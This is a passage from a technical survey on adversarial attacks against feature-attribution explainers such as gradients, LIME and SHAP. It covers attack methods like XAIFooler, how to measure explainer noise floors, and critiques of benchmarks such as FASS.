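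The measure D has to respond smoothly to small changes in the input, so that the search can follow its gradient. Spearman correlation doesn't qualify, since it stays constant until two features swap places and then jumps. Ghorbani and colleagues used three smooth substitutes:

- The top-k attack lowers the total importance of the k pixels that ranked highest in the clean image.
- The mass-centre attack moves the importance-weighted average position as far as possible from where it started.
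- The targeted attack raises the total importance of a region that the attacker picks, such as the cloud above a truck.

The search then resembles a repeated sign method. At each step, it moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases D and clips any pixel that has moved by more than ε. After 300 steps, it returns the image with the largest D among those that kept their label.

This works because the gradient of a curved function varies from point to point. For a small perturbation δ, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the score's second derivatives. A linear model has H = 0, so perturbing the input does not change its gradient.

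Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate the role of dimension with the simplest curved model, S = g(w·x), a weighted sum passed through a nonlinear function g. A sign step changes each feature's gradient by the relative amount

ε × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) × g″ / g′

If all d weights are equal and their squares add up to 1, their absolute values add up to √d, which is 2 for four features and 100 for ten thousand. A change too small to notice in any single pixel can therefore have a large combined effect.

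This example doesn't explain reordering, though, because the relative change is the same for every feature. The ranking therefore stays the same, as do the scaled importances that the paper's own attacks are designed to change. Reordering requires curvature that affects features differently. For example, the score S = a²/2 + b²/2 has slopes a and b. Moving from (1, 0.9) to (0.94, 0.96) reverses the order of the slopes, while the score falls only from 0.905 to 0.903. With a background of zeros, the order of the SHAP values also reverses, as they change from 0.500 and 0.405 to 0.442 and 0.461.

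That step is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the score barely moved. Ghorbani and colleagues found something similar in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Across 1,000 images, the direction that changed the explanation fastest was close to perpendicular to the one that changed the prediction fastest. An attacker can therefore often change the explanation without changing the label.

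The gradient of a ReLU network changes only at the network's kinks, where it jumps. Attributions can therefore still change, but the second derivatives are zero everywhere else and can't guide the search for a perturbation. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation to generate the perturbed images, then confirmed that the images worked against the original network.

They tested the attacks on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs with three explainers: plain gradients, integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a reference image) and DeepLIFT (which passes credit back through the network, relative to a reference). With random sign noise at ε = 8, presumably on the usual 0–255 pixel scale, the top 1,000 pixels before and after the noise overlapped by less than 30% on average. The top-k and mass-centre attacks reduced both overlap and rank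 correlation much further. Integrated gradients was the most stable of the three explainers.

Random noise replaced most of the top 1,000 pixels but didn't substantially change the overall shape of the importance maps. Much of the lost overlap probably came from importance moving to nearby pixels, so overlap can exaggerate how unstable an explainer is. The two attacks were about equally strong by rank correlation and overlap, but the mass-centre attack changed the maps more visibly.

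The paper also reports attacks on influence functions, which rank training images instead of pixels by their effect on a prediction. With ε = 8, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five on average, and the influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise of about ε = 10 still left a rank correlation of 0.8, so the direction of the perturbation mattered much more here than its size.

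Ghorbani and colleagues didn't attack LIME, so none of these results are about it. They blame the network rather than the gradient methods. A gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images.

### When there is no gradient to follow

The recipe above does not work for LIME and KernelSHAP because their attributions depend on random samples and may not change when x changes slightly, unless x crosses one of LIME's bin edges or a tree model's split points.

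An attacker can estimate a gradient by finite differences, nudging one feature at a time and explaining each nudged input. With 30 features and 300 steps, attacking one input takes 9,300 explanations. That requires 46.5 million model runs at LIME's default of 5,000 samples, or nearly 2 billion with KernelSHAP's default settings and 100 background rows. Even then, the estimate may be useless. In one experiment, a finite-difference attack barely changed XGBoost's predictions.

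Randomness in the explainer can also make an ineffective attack look successful. Suppose LIME's ρ against the clean explanation varies from run to run around 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and none of 100 candidate perturbations has any real effect. If the variation is normally distributed, the lowest of the 100 values will average about 0.77, and a search that keeps the lowest value would report a successful attack. Fixing the random seed makes the search repeatable, but the search then fits the perturbation to one particular random sample. Either way, the final pair of inputs has to be explained again with new seeds before the correlation means much.

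Sampled explanations can also fail outright. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) show a SHAP explanation of a harmless Android app in which every attribution is zero. They attribute this to the sampling, since the classifier has far more benign features than malicious ones and random changes may never switch the label. Because every feature is tied, an attacker who could move inputs into such a region would remove the ranking rather than reorder it.

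An attack can do without the missing gradient by avoiding a search. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) attacks image classifiers in a single step, using only the model's predictions and explanations. It takes an image from the class that the model ranks second for the original, choosing one that the model classifies with high confidence, and blends that image's most important pixel values faintly into the original. The procedure doesn't force the label to stay the same. It relies on the weakness of the blend to preserve the label, and the average change in confidence was mostly under 5%.

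The measure is the total absolute change in attribution as a percentage of the original total, with Gaussian noise as a control. On a vision transformer explained by DeepLIFT SHAP, which approximates SHAP values for neural networks, injecting 10% of the positive features at a blend weight of 3% changed the explanation by 71.9%, against 31.5% for noise. The results for ResNet-18, a convolutional network, are less convincing. With the same explainer and blend weight, noise changed the explanation more than injection did, by 15.1% against 11.5% at 1% of the features and by 29.1% against 27.2% at 5%.

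Noise outperformed the attack in both of those settings at all five blend weights, even though it kept the image more similar to the original by the paper's similarity index. The attack did better only when it injected 10% of the features or more. The paper's claim that the method significantly outperforms the baseline at equal blend weights is therefore too broad. These percentages also measure the size of the attributions, so they don't show how much the ranking changed.

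### XAIFooler: a search aimed at LIME itself

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, attacked LIME directly with XAIFooler, a search that replaces words in a document. The text version of LIME deletes random words, runs the classifier on what remains, and fits a linear model to find which words mattered. In one example, replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" in a description of symptoms moved one of the words in "joint pain" from third to eleventh in LIME's ranking, while the predicted diagnosis remained peptic ulcers.

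The search minimises the similarity between the two explanations under four constraints:

1. The predicted class stays the same.
2. The new document stays close in meaning to the old one, according to an automatic similarity score.
3. The search replaces at most 10% of the words, with a minimum allowance of three for short texts.
4. The k top-ranked words of the original explanation stay in the document.

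Without the fourth constraint, an attack could change the explanation by deleting words that appear in it. Burger and colleagues criticise an earlier attack on LIME by Sinha and colleagues for allowing this, and for using only 500 samples per explanation, which makes LIME look less stable than it is.

XAIFooler first excludes the top k words and common function words. It sorts the rest by how much deleting each one changes the prediction, largest effect first. Working down this list, it tries replacements with the same part of speech and a similar meaning. It keeps a replacement only if it further lowers the similarity between the original and new feature rankings without breaking a constraint. Similarity is measured by rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top of the list. The attack is slow, taking from about three minutes per document for the shortest texts to more than nine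 for film reviews.

The experiments covered three language models (DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa) on three datasets: film reviews averaging 230 tokens, symptom descriptions averaging 29, and short sentences for gender-bias classification averaging 11. The top k were the first five, three and two words respectively, and LIME used 4,500, 2,500 and 1,500 samples. Averaged over the nine combinations, the published results are:

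| What changed | Absolute change in rank | 1 − Spearman in the top k | Share of top k kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (LIME's own instability) | 2.67 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Random words | 3.51 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Words chosen by distance between attributions | 5.00 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Words chosen by XAIFooler | 6.11 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The paper reports that XAIFooler changes these three measures by +128%, +101% and −14.63% relative to LIME's inherent instability. On the third measure, a decrease is better for the attacker. Relative to the next-best method, which guides the same search by the distance between attributions, the changes are +22%, +16% and −3.15%.

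LIME keeps 85% of the top words when it is rerun on an unchanged document. Replacing words at random lowers this to 79% (the random-word row), and XAIFooler lowers it to 73%, so the targeted search accounts for only about half of the extra loss. It accounts for around three quarters of the movement in rank. The attack clearly has a larger effect than random replacement, but a reader who saw only "+128%" would probably overestimate how much of that came from targeted word choice.

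On the gender-bias sentences, the distance-guided search removed more of the top words than XAIFooler did for two of the three models. With DistilBERT, XAIFooler kept 71% of the top words and random replacement kept 72%. These sentences average 11 tokens and the search may replace three, so even random replacement can change much of a sentence.

Yang and colleagues find that LIME is the most stable of five explainers. When they replaced one word in short film reviews classified by BERT, LIME's rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the originals, compared with 0.48 for plain gradients. This is compatible with the finding of Burger and colleagues, who compare LIME with its own reruns rather than with other explainers. Yang's search also starts by replacing the words that matter most to the prediction, so some of the change it measures correctly reflects the loss of an important word.

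*Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) reuses XAIFooler's general search procedure but counts an attack as successful once the similarity passes a chosen threshold. The threshold depends on the similarity measure, and Burger, Walter and Le (2024) found in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* that an overly sensitive measure exaggerates LIME's vulnerability.

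### Perturbed inputs that could not exist

An attack result is less useful if the perturbed input could never occur. XAIFooler's perturbed documents scored about 0.89 out of 1 for similarity of meaning, but their perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, was roughly two to four times that of the originals. In one hate-speech example, XAIFooler replaced "think" with "thinking", which was ungrammatical and already appeared elsewhere in the sentence. "Thinking" rose from fifth place to first. LIME deletes every occurrence of a word together, so the replacement also changed the "thinking" feature by adding an occurrence to it.

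Unrealistic inputs are harder to spot in tables, because an impossible row of numbers can look like a real one. The sign method changes each feature separately, although many features constrain each other. Someone's years in a job can't exceed their age, and a monthly repayment depends on the amount borrowed, the interest rate and the term. An attack that ignores these links can produce an applicant who couldn't exist. The model had no such applicants in its training data, so its behaviour, and the explanation of it, may be more or less arbitrary.

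Binary features need a different size limit, and the natural one is the number of features flipped. One of the systems that Warnecke and colleagues studied detects malicious PDF files from 135 features converted to zeros and ones. If ε is 0.2, no valid change is possible, and if ε is 1, the attack may flip all 135. Limiting the number of flips isn't enough, because some features are related. For example, the counts of the markers that open and close a data stream should match in a well-formed file. The attack is also realistic only if someone can build a working PDF with the changed features.

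Vascotto and colleagues compared two ways of generating neighbours for tabular data. The first adds random noise to numerical features and occasionally switches a categorical feature to another value. The second picks a medoid, a real row that represents a cluster of similar rows, and moves the input towards it. By default, each numerical feature moves about 5% of the way, and each categorical feature has a 5% chance of taking the medoid's value.

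Moving towards a real row preserves any linear relationship that holds in both rows, provided all the features move by the same fraction. It doesn't exactly preserve ratios or products, and copying categorical values one at a time can still create impossible combinations. The researchers also removed highly correlated features beforehand, which avoids part of the problem but changes the model under test.

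Explanations were more stable on average among the medoid-based neighbours than among those made with random noise. This fits the idea that random noise moves inputs out of the region where the model has seen data, but doesn't prove it. The researchers tuned both methods so that at least 95% of neighbours kept their label, but this doesn't guarantee that the two kinds of neighbour were equally far from the input.

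For a more independent check, they trained three networks on each dataset and tested whether the stability score could distinguish inputs on which the networks agreed from those on which they didn't. They measured this by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the better of two ways to combine explainers in each case, medoid-based neighbours did best on five of the seven usable datasets, though by less than 0.01 on one of them. Random neighbours did best on the other two, with a large gap on the census dataset (0.83 to 0.70). The more realistic medoid-based neighbours are therefore the better default, but they don't always give the more informative score.

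The study left out LIME and SHAP because of their known instability. An attack could use the study's neighbour generator to search among moves towards real rows instead of all moves up to ε. The random control would also be fairer, since the noise and the attack would draw on the same set of plausible inputs.

### A failed search shows only that this search failed

A search that finds no damaging perturbation may have missed one. In the loan example, suppose a researcher tries all sixteen ways of moving every feature by the full 0.2 and discards the one that flips the label. The lowest ρ among the other fifteen is 0.8. The approved applicant with a ρ of 0.6 lies within the same limit, but reaching it requires smaller changes that differ in size from feature to feature.

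The results of published attacks also depend on such details. When Burger and colleagues made XAIFooler choose words in random order, the average change in rank fell from 6.11 to 4.63. When Yang and colleagues did the same on BERT, the correlation for plain gradients rose from 0.48 to 0.62. Each comparison kept the explainers and models the same and weakened only the search.

A successful attack therefore proves more than a failed one. A single valid input with a ρ of 0.6, confirmed with new random seeds if the explainer is stochastic, proves that the worst case within the perturbation limit is 0.6 or lower. A hundred failed attempts don't establish a lower bound on the worst case. They are better evidence of stability if the same search succeeds against another explainer or at a larger ε, because that shows the search can work.

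## Measuring the explainer's own randomness first

A rank correlation of 0.9 after an attack on LIME means little if two LIME runs on the clean input also correlate at 0.9. The difference between two runs on the same input with different random seeds is the explainer's noise floor. (A seed is a number that determines a program's sequence of random draws.)

### Where the randomness comes from

LIME draws new artificial inputs on every run. With the default bins, it draws a bin for each feature and then a value inside that bin. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out that the second draw adds randomness. The surrogate takes only the bins as input, so two artificial inputs can be identical for the surrogate and still get different outputs from the model.

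According to *RelShap* (2026), KernelSHAP lists every feature set instead of sampling if its budget exceeds 2ⁿ − 2, the number of sets of n features that are neither empty nor full. The loan model has 14 such sets, so KernelSHAP runs with the same background data agree exactly.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, ran KernelSHAP 250 times on one prediction from a census dataset. Nearly all the error came from variance between runs rather than consistent bias. They proved that the variance of a modified KernelSHAP is inversely proportional to the number of sampled sets and conjectured the same for the original, which *Shapley Values* (2025) confirmed. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many sets.

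Drawing new background rows for each run adds a different kind of randomness, because it changes the quantity that SHAP estimates, so even an exact calculation varies. Suppose the bank uses 100 random applicants as the background, and income and debt are independent. The average income of the 100 varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.1, and so does their average debt. The clean applicant's income attribution is 0.90 minus the average income, and the debt attribution is −0.80 plus 0.8 times the average debt. In absolute size, income leads by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so debt ranks first in about 22% of draws. With 1,000 rows, debt ranks first in under 1% of draws.

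Rankings can vary more with real models. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained a neural network's predictions on a ten-feature consumer-credit dataset, using five random backgrounds of 100 rows each. The top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. KernelSHAP's budget was large enough to evaluate every subset of the features, so the backgrounds probably account for nearly all of the disagreement. On two smaller datasets, the most common top feature ranked first in 96–97% of runs.

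Summarising the training data by cluster centres made the runs agree much more. But on the consumer-credit data, 78% to 90% of the resulting explanations exceeded the paper's threshold for how much the top three features could differ from those in an explanation based on the full training data. A low noise floor can therefore simply mean that every run uses much the same compressed background.

### How large the floor can be

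Warnecke and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP three times on the same inputs to four security systems and measured the average top-k overlap between runs. They used the top ten features for three of the systems and the top 50 for DAMD, whose inputs can have 520,000 features.

| System | What it detects | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware, from app properties | 0.480 | 0.257 |
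| Mimicus+ | Malicious PDF files | 0.446 | 0.411 |
| DAMD | Android malware, from bytecode | 0.040 | 0.007 |
| VulDeePecker | Vulnerable source code | 0.446 | 0.440 |

Rerunning LIME on the same input to the PDF detector kept only 45% of its top ten features, so an attack that left 45% in place would have had no more effect than a rerun. VulDeePecker's inputs have only 50 tokens, so two random sets of ten would share 20% on average. The low overlap between reruns is partly due to the settings, since LIME used 500 artificial inputs, a tenth of its default for tables.

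Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, report a much smaller floor, an average difference of about 1% in SHAP values over 100 runs on one image of a handwritten digit. They suggest that such variation might partly explain why some attacks failed even though most of the changed features seemed to push towards the wrong class. But that pattern appeared in LIME explanations of malware classifiers, and a 1% floor for SHAP on one image is weak evidence about those explanations.

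The floor also differs between inputs and models. *S-LIME* (2021) reports 100 LIME runs on one patient in a breast-cancer dataset, in which only three features consistently made the top five. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) reports the same five features consistently over 50 runs on a model of the COMPAS reoffending score. A researcher therefore needs to measure the floor on the attack's starting inputs, with the same settings.

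### Comparing an attack with the floor

The procedure needs no new software, only more runs:

1. Explain the clean input with several seeds and compute the chosen measure for every pair of runs. Five runs give ten pairs.
2. Repeat this at the perturbed input. The attack may have moved it somewhere noisier, such as a point with several pieces of boundary at similar distances, where LIME's runs tend to disagree more.
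3. Compute the same measure between each clean run and each perturbed run, using different seeds.
4. Compare the results of step 3 with those of steps 1 and 2.

If clean runs have a median correlation of 0.94 with each other and 0.60 with the perturbed runs, the attack clearly changed the rankings. If the correlation with the perturbed runs is 0.93 instead, a user comparing two single runs couldn't tell the attack from a rerun. Between these extremes, it helps to measure how often two clean runs differ by at least as much as a clean run typically differs from a perturbed one. Ten pairs of clean runs are too few to estimate a rate around 5% for a single input, so the researcher needs more seeds or has to pool many inputs.

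Pooled pairs are not independent when they share a run. Twenty runs on one input give 190 pairs, but these still describe only one input. Confidence intervals should therefore be computed by resampling whole inputs instead of pairs.

Both comparisons also have to use the same measure. *BayLIME* (2020) uses Kendall's W, which measures agreement across all repeated runs at once, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For five runs without ties, a W of 0.90 corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of 0.875. Comparing that W with an attack's Spearman correlation of 0.88 would wrongly suggest that the attack slightly reduced agreement.

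### One seed or two

If a researcher explains the clean and perturbed inputs with the same seed, KernelSHAP tries the same feature sets at both inputs and LIME uses the same random draws, so most of the difference between the two rankings comes from the perturbation. With different seeds, the difference also includes the explainer's noise, as it does for users who explain the two inputs separately without fixing a seed.

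Both comparisons are useful, but mixing them can give absurd results. In the bank example with 100 random background rows, a sign step of only ε = 0.02 changes the attributions only slightly. Averaged over backgrounds, income falls from 0.90 to 0.88 and debt increases in size from 0.80 to 0.816, so income still ranks higher. The table gives the probability that the two explanations rank these features in different orders.

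| Inputs compared | Same background | Different backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and clean | 0% | 34% |
| Clean and perturbed | 9% | 39% |

The attack makes disagreement more likely in both columns, by 9 percentage points with a shared background and by 5 with separate ones. But a researcher who used one seed to measure the attack and different seeds to measure the floor would compare 9% with 34% and wrongly conclude that the attacked explanation was more stable than a repeated clean one.

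Using the same seed doesn't always remove the noise. If an attack on a text changes the number of distinct words, LIME may delete different words even with the same seed. The seed may also have no effect, as Hwang and colleagues found when KernelSHAP had to sample feature sets. A quick check is to explain the clean input twice with one seed and confirm that the attributions are identical, then confirm that a different seed changes them.

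*Explainability Fact Sheets* suggests fixing one random seed for everyone to get consistent explanations. This makes LIME repeatable, but the explanation still depends just as much on the particular samples that seed produces.

### A preprocessing change measured against the floor

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Parv Patel measured how much SHAP and LIME explanations vary between repeated runs on the same inputs. Patel trained a random forest on twelve features from the UCI Adult census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then kept the model fixed. Before a person's age reached the model, Patel replaced it with the midpoint of a bin, using three, five or ten bins. The bins had either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people, which gives six conditions. In each condition, Patel ran KernelSHAP three times and LIME five times on each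 of the same 120 people.

Binning the ages is a preprocessing change, not an attack. Nobody chose the new ages to disrupt the rankings, so the results don't measure the worst case. For KernelSHAP, the binning also changes the ages in the background data, which an attack on the input would leave unchanged.

The first two numeric columns show the median change in age's attribution divided by the same explainer's noise floor. The last two show the median Spearman correlation with the original ranking.

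| Age bins | SHAP change ÷ floor | LIME change ÷ floor | SHAP ρ | LIME ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 0.979 | 0.986 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| No change, new seed | 1 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.944 |

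SHAP's age attribution changed by 2.4 to 59 times its noise floor across the six conditions. LIME's also changed in all six, but by more than its noise floor in only two, both with three bins. Without the floor, a reader could easily have concluded that the binning caused all six LIME changes.

The rankings hardly changed. With twelve features, a ρ of 0.993 means that two neighbours swapped places, and 0.979 means that one feature moved past two others. The median top-3 overlap was 1.00 throughout. Yet with three equal-width bins, SHAP's age attribution changed by a median of about 5% of the total absolute attribution. Binning directly changes only one of the twelve features, so it has limited scope to reorder the rest. An attack that can change every feature has more scope to do so, and one shouldn't expect correlations of 0.98 there.

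Mixing seeds also affected LIME's correlations, which were at least 0.986 after binning but only 0.944 between two runs on unchanged data. Patel used the same seed to compare the original and binned explanations but different seeds to measure the noise floor. The paper points this out and concludes only that binning affects LIME's ranking less than a rerun with a different seed does. For the same reason, LIME's ratios below 1 don't show that binning had no effect. SHAP's ratios are more convincing because the change due to binning is larger than the noise that the shared seed removed.

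The SHAP floor appears to include only the randomness from sampling feature sets, with the same 40 background rows used in every run. Drawing new rows for each run would probably have raised the floor, perhaps by a lot.

The experiment also can't show why SHAP responded more than LIME. One possible reason is that under SHAP's sum rule, a change in the prediction has to show up in some of the attributions, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb it. Consistent with this, changes in SHAP's age attribution correlated with changes in the predicted probability at 0.42 to 0.76, against about 0.1 for LIME. But LIME may also smooth over the steps between bins, or its noise may hide an effect similar in size to SHAP's. The experiment also covers only one dataset, one feature and one type of model.

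### Settings to fix and report

The floor depends on the explainer's settings, so a reported correlation needs these alongside it:

- **Sample counts.** These are the number of feature sets for KernelSHAP and the number of artificial inputs for LIME. Patel used 1,500 and 5,000. They aren't equivalent budgets, because KernelSHAP runs the model on every background row for each feature set.
- **Background rows.** A report should give their number, say whether each run draws new ones, and say whether they are real rows or cluster centres. Patel used real rows because the data stored categories as whole-number codes. A cluster centre could have had a fractional code for occupation, which the model would have read as no occupation at all.
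- **Kernel width and sampling spread.** In a synthetic test by Zhang and colleagues, LIME at its default spread mostly picked features that divided the whole dataset into regions. Dividing the spread by ten brought out the three features that mattered near the input. A setting can therefore give consistent rankings that describe the wrong neighbourhood.
- **LIME's default binning.** Patel turned it off, since it would have binned age even in the supposedly unchanged data.
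- **Regularisation.** The tied zeros from KernelSHAP's default feature selection inflate the correlation. Suppose the same ten of 30 features are non-zero in both explanations, but in exactly reversed order. If the software ranks the twenty zeros by column order both times, ρ is still 0.93. Giving tied features their average rank lowers it only to 0.90. Patel avoided this by turning the selection off.
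- **Units.** Raising the log-odds from 4 to 5 raises the probability by 0.011, but raising them from −0.5 to 0.5 raises it by 0.245. The same attack can therefore look large in one unit and negligible in the other. The floor has to be in the same unit as the attack's effect. Raw SHAP and LIME values need rescaling before anyone compares their sizes, because an unbinned LIME coefficient is a slope per standard deviation of the feature.

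## Comparing explanations when the predicted class has changed

When an attack changes the predicted class, the explanations before and after it describe different predictions. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) argue in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* that comparing them doesn't make sense, because an attribution explains one particular prediction and should change when that prediction does. On this view, a low correlation between the two explanations shows that the model is fragile, not the explainer.

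The opposing argument is based on how people use explanations. In network security, analysts use attributions to check alerts and decide which ones to pursue. In *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) therefore treat explanations that change under attack as a security concern in themselves. Whether the model or the explainer caused the change, the analyst sees a different list of features and usually can't tell which was responsible.

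The argument for excluding pairs whose predicted class flipped is strong when the software explains whichever class the model predicts, because the two sets of attributions then refer to different outputs. The argument is weaker when both explanations refer to the score of a fixed class, because SHAP calculates those attributions the same way on both sides of the decision boundary. In example A, the correlation for one flipped pair was 0.8, 1 or −1, and only the −1 came from switching classes. A new ranking can also describe the model correctly whether or not the label changes, as in example B, so a flip is a poor test of whether an explainer was right to change its ranking.

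### A benchmark that scores only unchanged predictions

The Feature Attribution Stability Suite (FASS) alters photographs in five ordinary ways: a 15° rotation, a 20-pixel sideways shift, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise and heavy JPEG compression. These changes aren't designed to fool the model, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar state that FASS doesn't measure robustness to attack. FASS scores the explanations for a pair of images only if the model's top class is the same for both.

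The tests covered four neural networks and about 70,000 photographs from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO. The explainers included LIME and GradientSHAP, which approximates SHAP values by averaging gradients at random points between the image and a reference image. The composite FASS score is the average of three measures of similarity between the two attribution maps: structural similarity (agreement between local patterns), Spearman correlation, and the overlap between their 100 highest values as a share of all the values in either top 100.

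FASS rescales Spearman correlation to (ρ + 1)/2, so that unrelated rankings score 0.5. The table gives both versions.

| Dataset | Explainer | Structural similarity | Rescaled Spearman | ρ | Top-100 overlap | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 |
| ImageNet | GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| CIFAR-10 | LIME | 0.363 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.131 | 0.368 |
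| CIFAR-10 | GradientSHAP | 0.762 | 0.643 | 0.29 | 0.078 | 0.494 |
| COCO | LIME | 0.333 | 0.553 | 0.11 | 0.065 | 0.320 |
| COCO | GradientSHAP | 0.690 | 0.555 | 0.11 | 0.031 | 0.426 |

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that LIME preserves the relative order of features comparatively well, but its rescaled score of 0.58 corresponds to a ρ of only 0.16, which is close to no correlation.

The retention rates, or percentages of pairs that kept their top class, are also inconsistent. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* reports an average of 63.3% for ImageNet in its main text. It also lists the highest rate for any combination of network and dataset under each perturbation: 88.1% for rotation, 0.6% for shifting, 9.0% for brightness, 94.4% for noise and 11.7% for JPEG. These maxima average 40.8%, so ImageNet's average can't be higher than that. The 63.3% may cover only rotation and noise,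 since ImageNet's rates for those two in the supplement average 63.3%. Over all five perturbations, ImageNet averages about 25%, which is lower than COCO's 28.9%, so the claim that ImageNet predictions are the most stable doesn't hold.

The main paper also reports that every condition retained at least 553 pairs. But many conditions have retention rates below 0.1%, which would be fewer than 40 pairs even among the 40,000 ImageNet photographs. It is also odd that noise leaves about 71% of ImageNet predictions unchanged while JPEG compression leaves almost none. This looks more like a processing error than a property of four widely used networks. The paper's warning that up to 99% of unfiltered pairs compare different predictions depends on these near-zero rates.

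The main paper and its supplement also report conflicting stability scores. For LIME on COCO, the supplement lists 20 composite scores, one for each combination of network and perturbation. The lowest is 0.413, so no weighting of them can produce the main paper's average of 0.320. The COCO networks also had new output layers, apparently without further training, so their predicted classes may have been more or less arbitrary.

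FASS also handles rotation badly, because it compares the maps position by position without rotating the second one back. A 15° rotation moves a pixel 80 pixels from the centre by about 21 pixels, so an explainer that followed the object perfectly would get a lower score. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that rotation breaks the alignment, but they count the resulting drop in score as instability and conclude that noise-only benchmarks overestimate robustness.

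LIME's top-100 overlap is also hard to interpret because many attribution values are tied. LIME divides each image into about 100 segments and gives every pixel in a segment the same attribution. A map has 150,528 values (three colours for each of 224 × 224 pixels), so a segment contains about 1,500 of them on average. The top 100 values usually lie inside one segment, and which of its tied values are included depends on the sorting routine. A low overlap could mean that a different segment ranked highest, or only that the outline of the same segment moved slightly. The Spearman calculation has a related problem, because it gives tied values different ranks.

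These numbers are a poor reference point for either explainer. Publishing the retention rate with every stability score is still good practice, because readers can then see how many pairs the score leaves out.

### What the filter removes

Excluding inputs whose predicted class changed is harmless with label-preserving attacks, which have to keep the class anyway. With a label-flipping attack, it leaves only the failed attempts. In one test by Maseno and colleagues, a repeated sign method changed 64% of a network's predictions, so a stability score computed after this filtering would cover only the other 36%.

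The inputs that survive are also unusual, because they tend to lie far from the decision boundary. Suppose a researcher attacks 100 inputs, 60 near the boundary and 40 far from it. A weak attack flips none of them and a strong attack flips all 60 of the nearby ones. With made-up average correlations, the results might be:

| Attack | ρ for 60 near inputs | ρ for 40 far inputs | ρ for all 100 | ρ after filtering |
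|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Strong | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The strong attack lowers the correlation in both groups, but the filtered score rises from 0.80 to 0.90. Filtered scores for two models also aren't comparable if the attack flips more labels on one than on the other.

The filter can also treat two nearly identical cases differently. In the loan example, a sign step of ε = 0.13 reduces the score to 0.003 and the loan is still approved, while ε = 0.14 reduces it to −0.026 and the bank refuses. The two perturbed applicants have the same SHAP ranking, and their attributions differ by at most 0.01, but the filter keeps the first and drops the second. It also treats the first applicant as unchanged, although that applicant has lost almost all of the original margin of 0.38. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention limiting the change in confidence as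 a possible refinement.

### Comparisons that keep the flipped inputs

The simplest alternative is to explain the same class for both the original and the perturbed input. One class is enough in a two-class model, but with more classes, a researcher should explain both the originally predicted class and the new one.

Comparing explanations for only one class may not be enough. In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) designed attacks that flipped an image classifier's label while changing the explanation as little as possible. When the attack had to preserve only the original class's explanation map, it succeeded, but the new class's map changed even more than under an ordinary attack. A researcher who compared only the original class's maps would have thought the explanation stable.

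They also prove that a flip can't leave both maps alone if the attributions for each class add up to that class's score. The argument is short:

1. The attributions for the original class must change, in total absolute size, by at least as much as that class's score falls.
2. The attributions for the new class must change by at least as much as its score rises.
3. A successful attack closes the gap between the two scores, so the two totals together are at least as large as the original gap.

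Boopathy and colleagues average the two totals, which gives a minimum of half the gap. The result also holds for SHAP with a fixed background, because the background average cancels when one explanation is subtracted from the other. In the loan example, which has a single log-odds score, any perturbation that leads to a refusal must change the attributions by a total of at least 0.38, and the sign step at ε = 0.2 changed them by 0.58. LIME doesn't satisfy the sum rule, so it has no such minimum.

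This minimum quantifies the claim that an explanation should change when the prediction does, but it applies only to the size of the change, not to the order of the features. In example A, increasing ε from 0.10 to 0.15 flips the label and changes the attributions by a total of 0.25, but the ranking by absolute value stays the same.

Reporting flipped and unflipped inputs separately avoids the misleading average in the table above. The strong attack's result would then be 0.50 for the 60 flipped inputs and 0.90 for the 40 unflipped ones. Flipping may not have caused this 0.40 difference, because the nearby inputs already had a lower correlation under the weak attack, which flipped nothing. Comparing inputs that started with similar scores would be fairer.

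To isolate the effect of crossing the decision boundary, a researcher can explain two points just on either side of it. The researcher finds them by repeatedly halving the line between x and x′, each time keeping the half whose ends have different predicted classes. Ten rounds require ten model runs and shrink the distance between the endpoints by a factor of 1,024, which leaves two almost identical inputs with different labels.

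The loan applicant's predicted class changes at ε ≈ 0.131. Between ε = 0.130 and ε = 0.132, the SHAP attributions change by a total of 0.006, about 1% of their change over the step to ε = 0.2, and the ranking stays the same. In example B, feature b falls from first place to an attribution of zero between a = 0.001 and a = −0.001, because the model itself switches features there.

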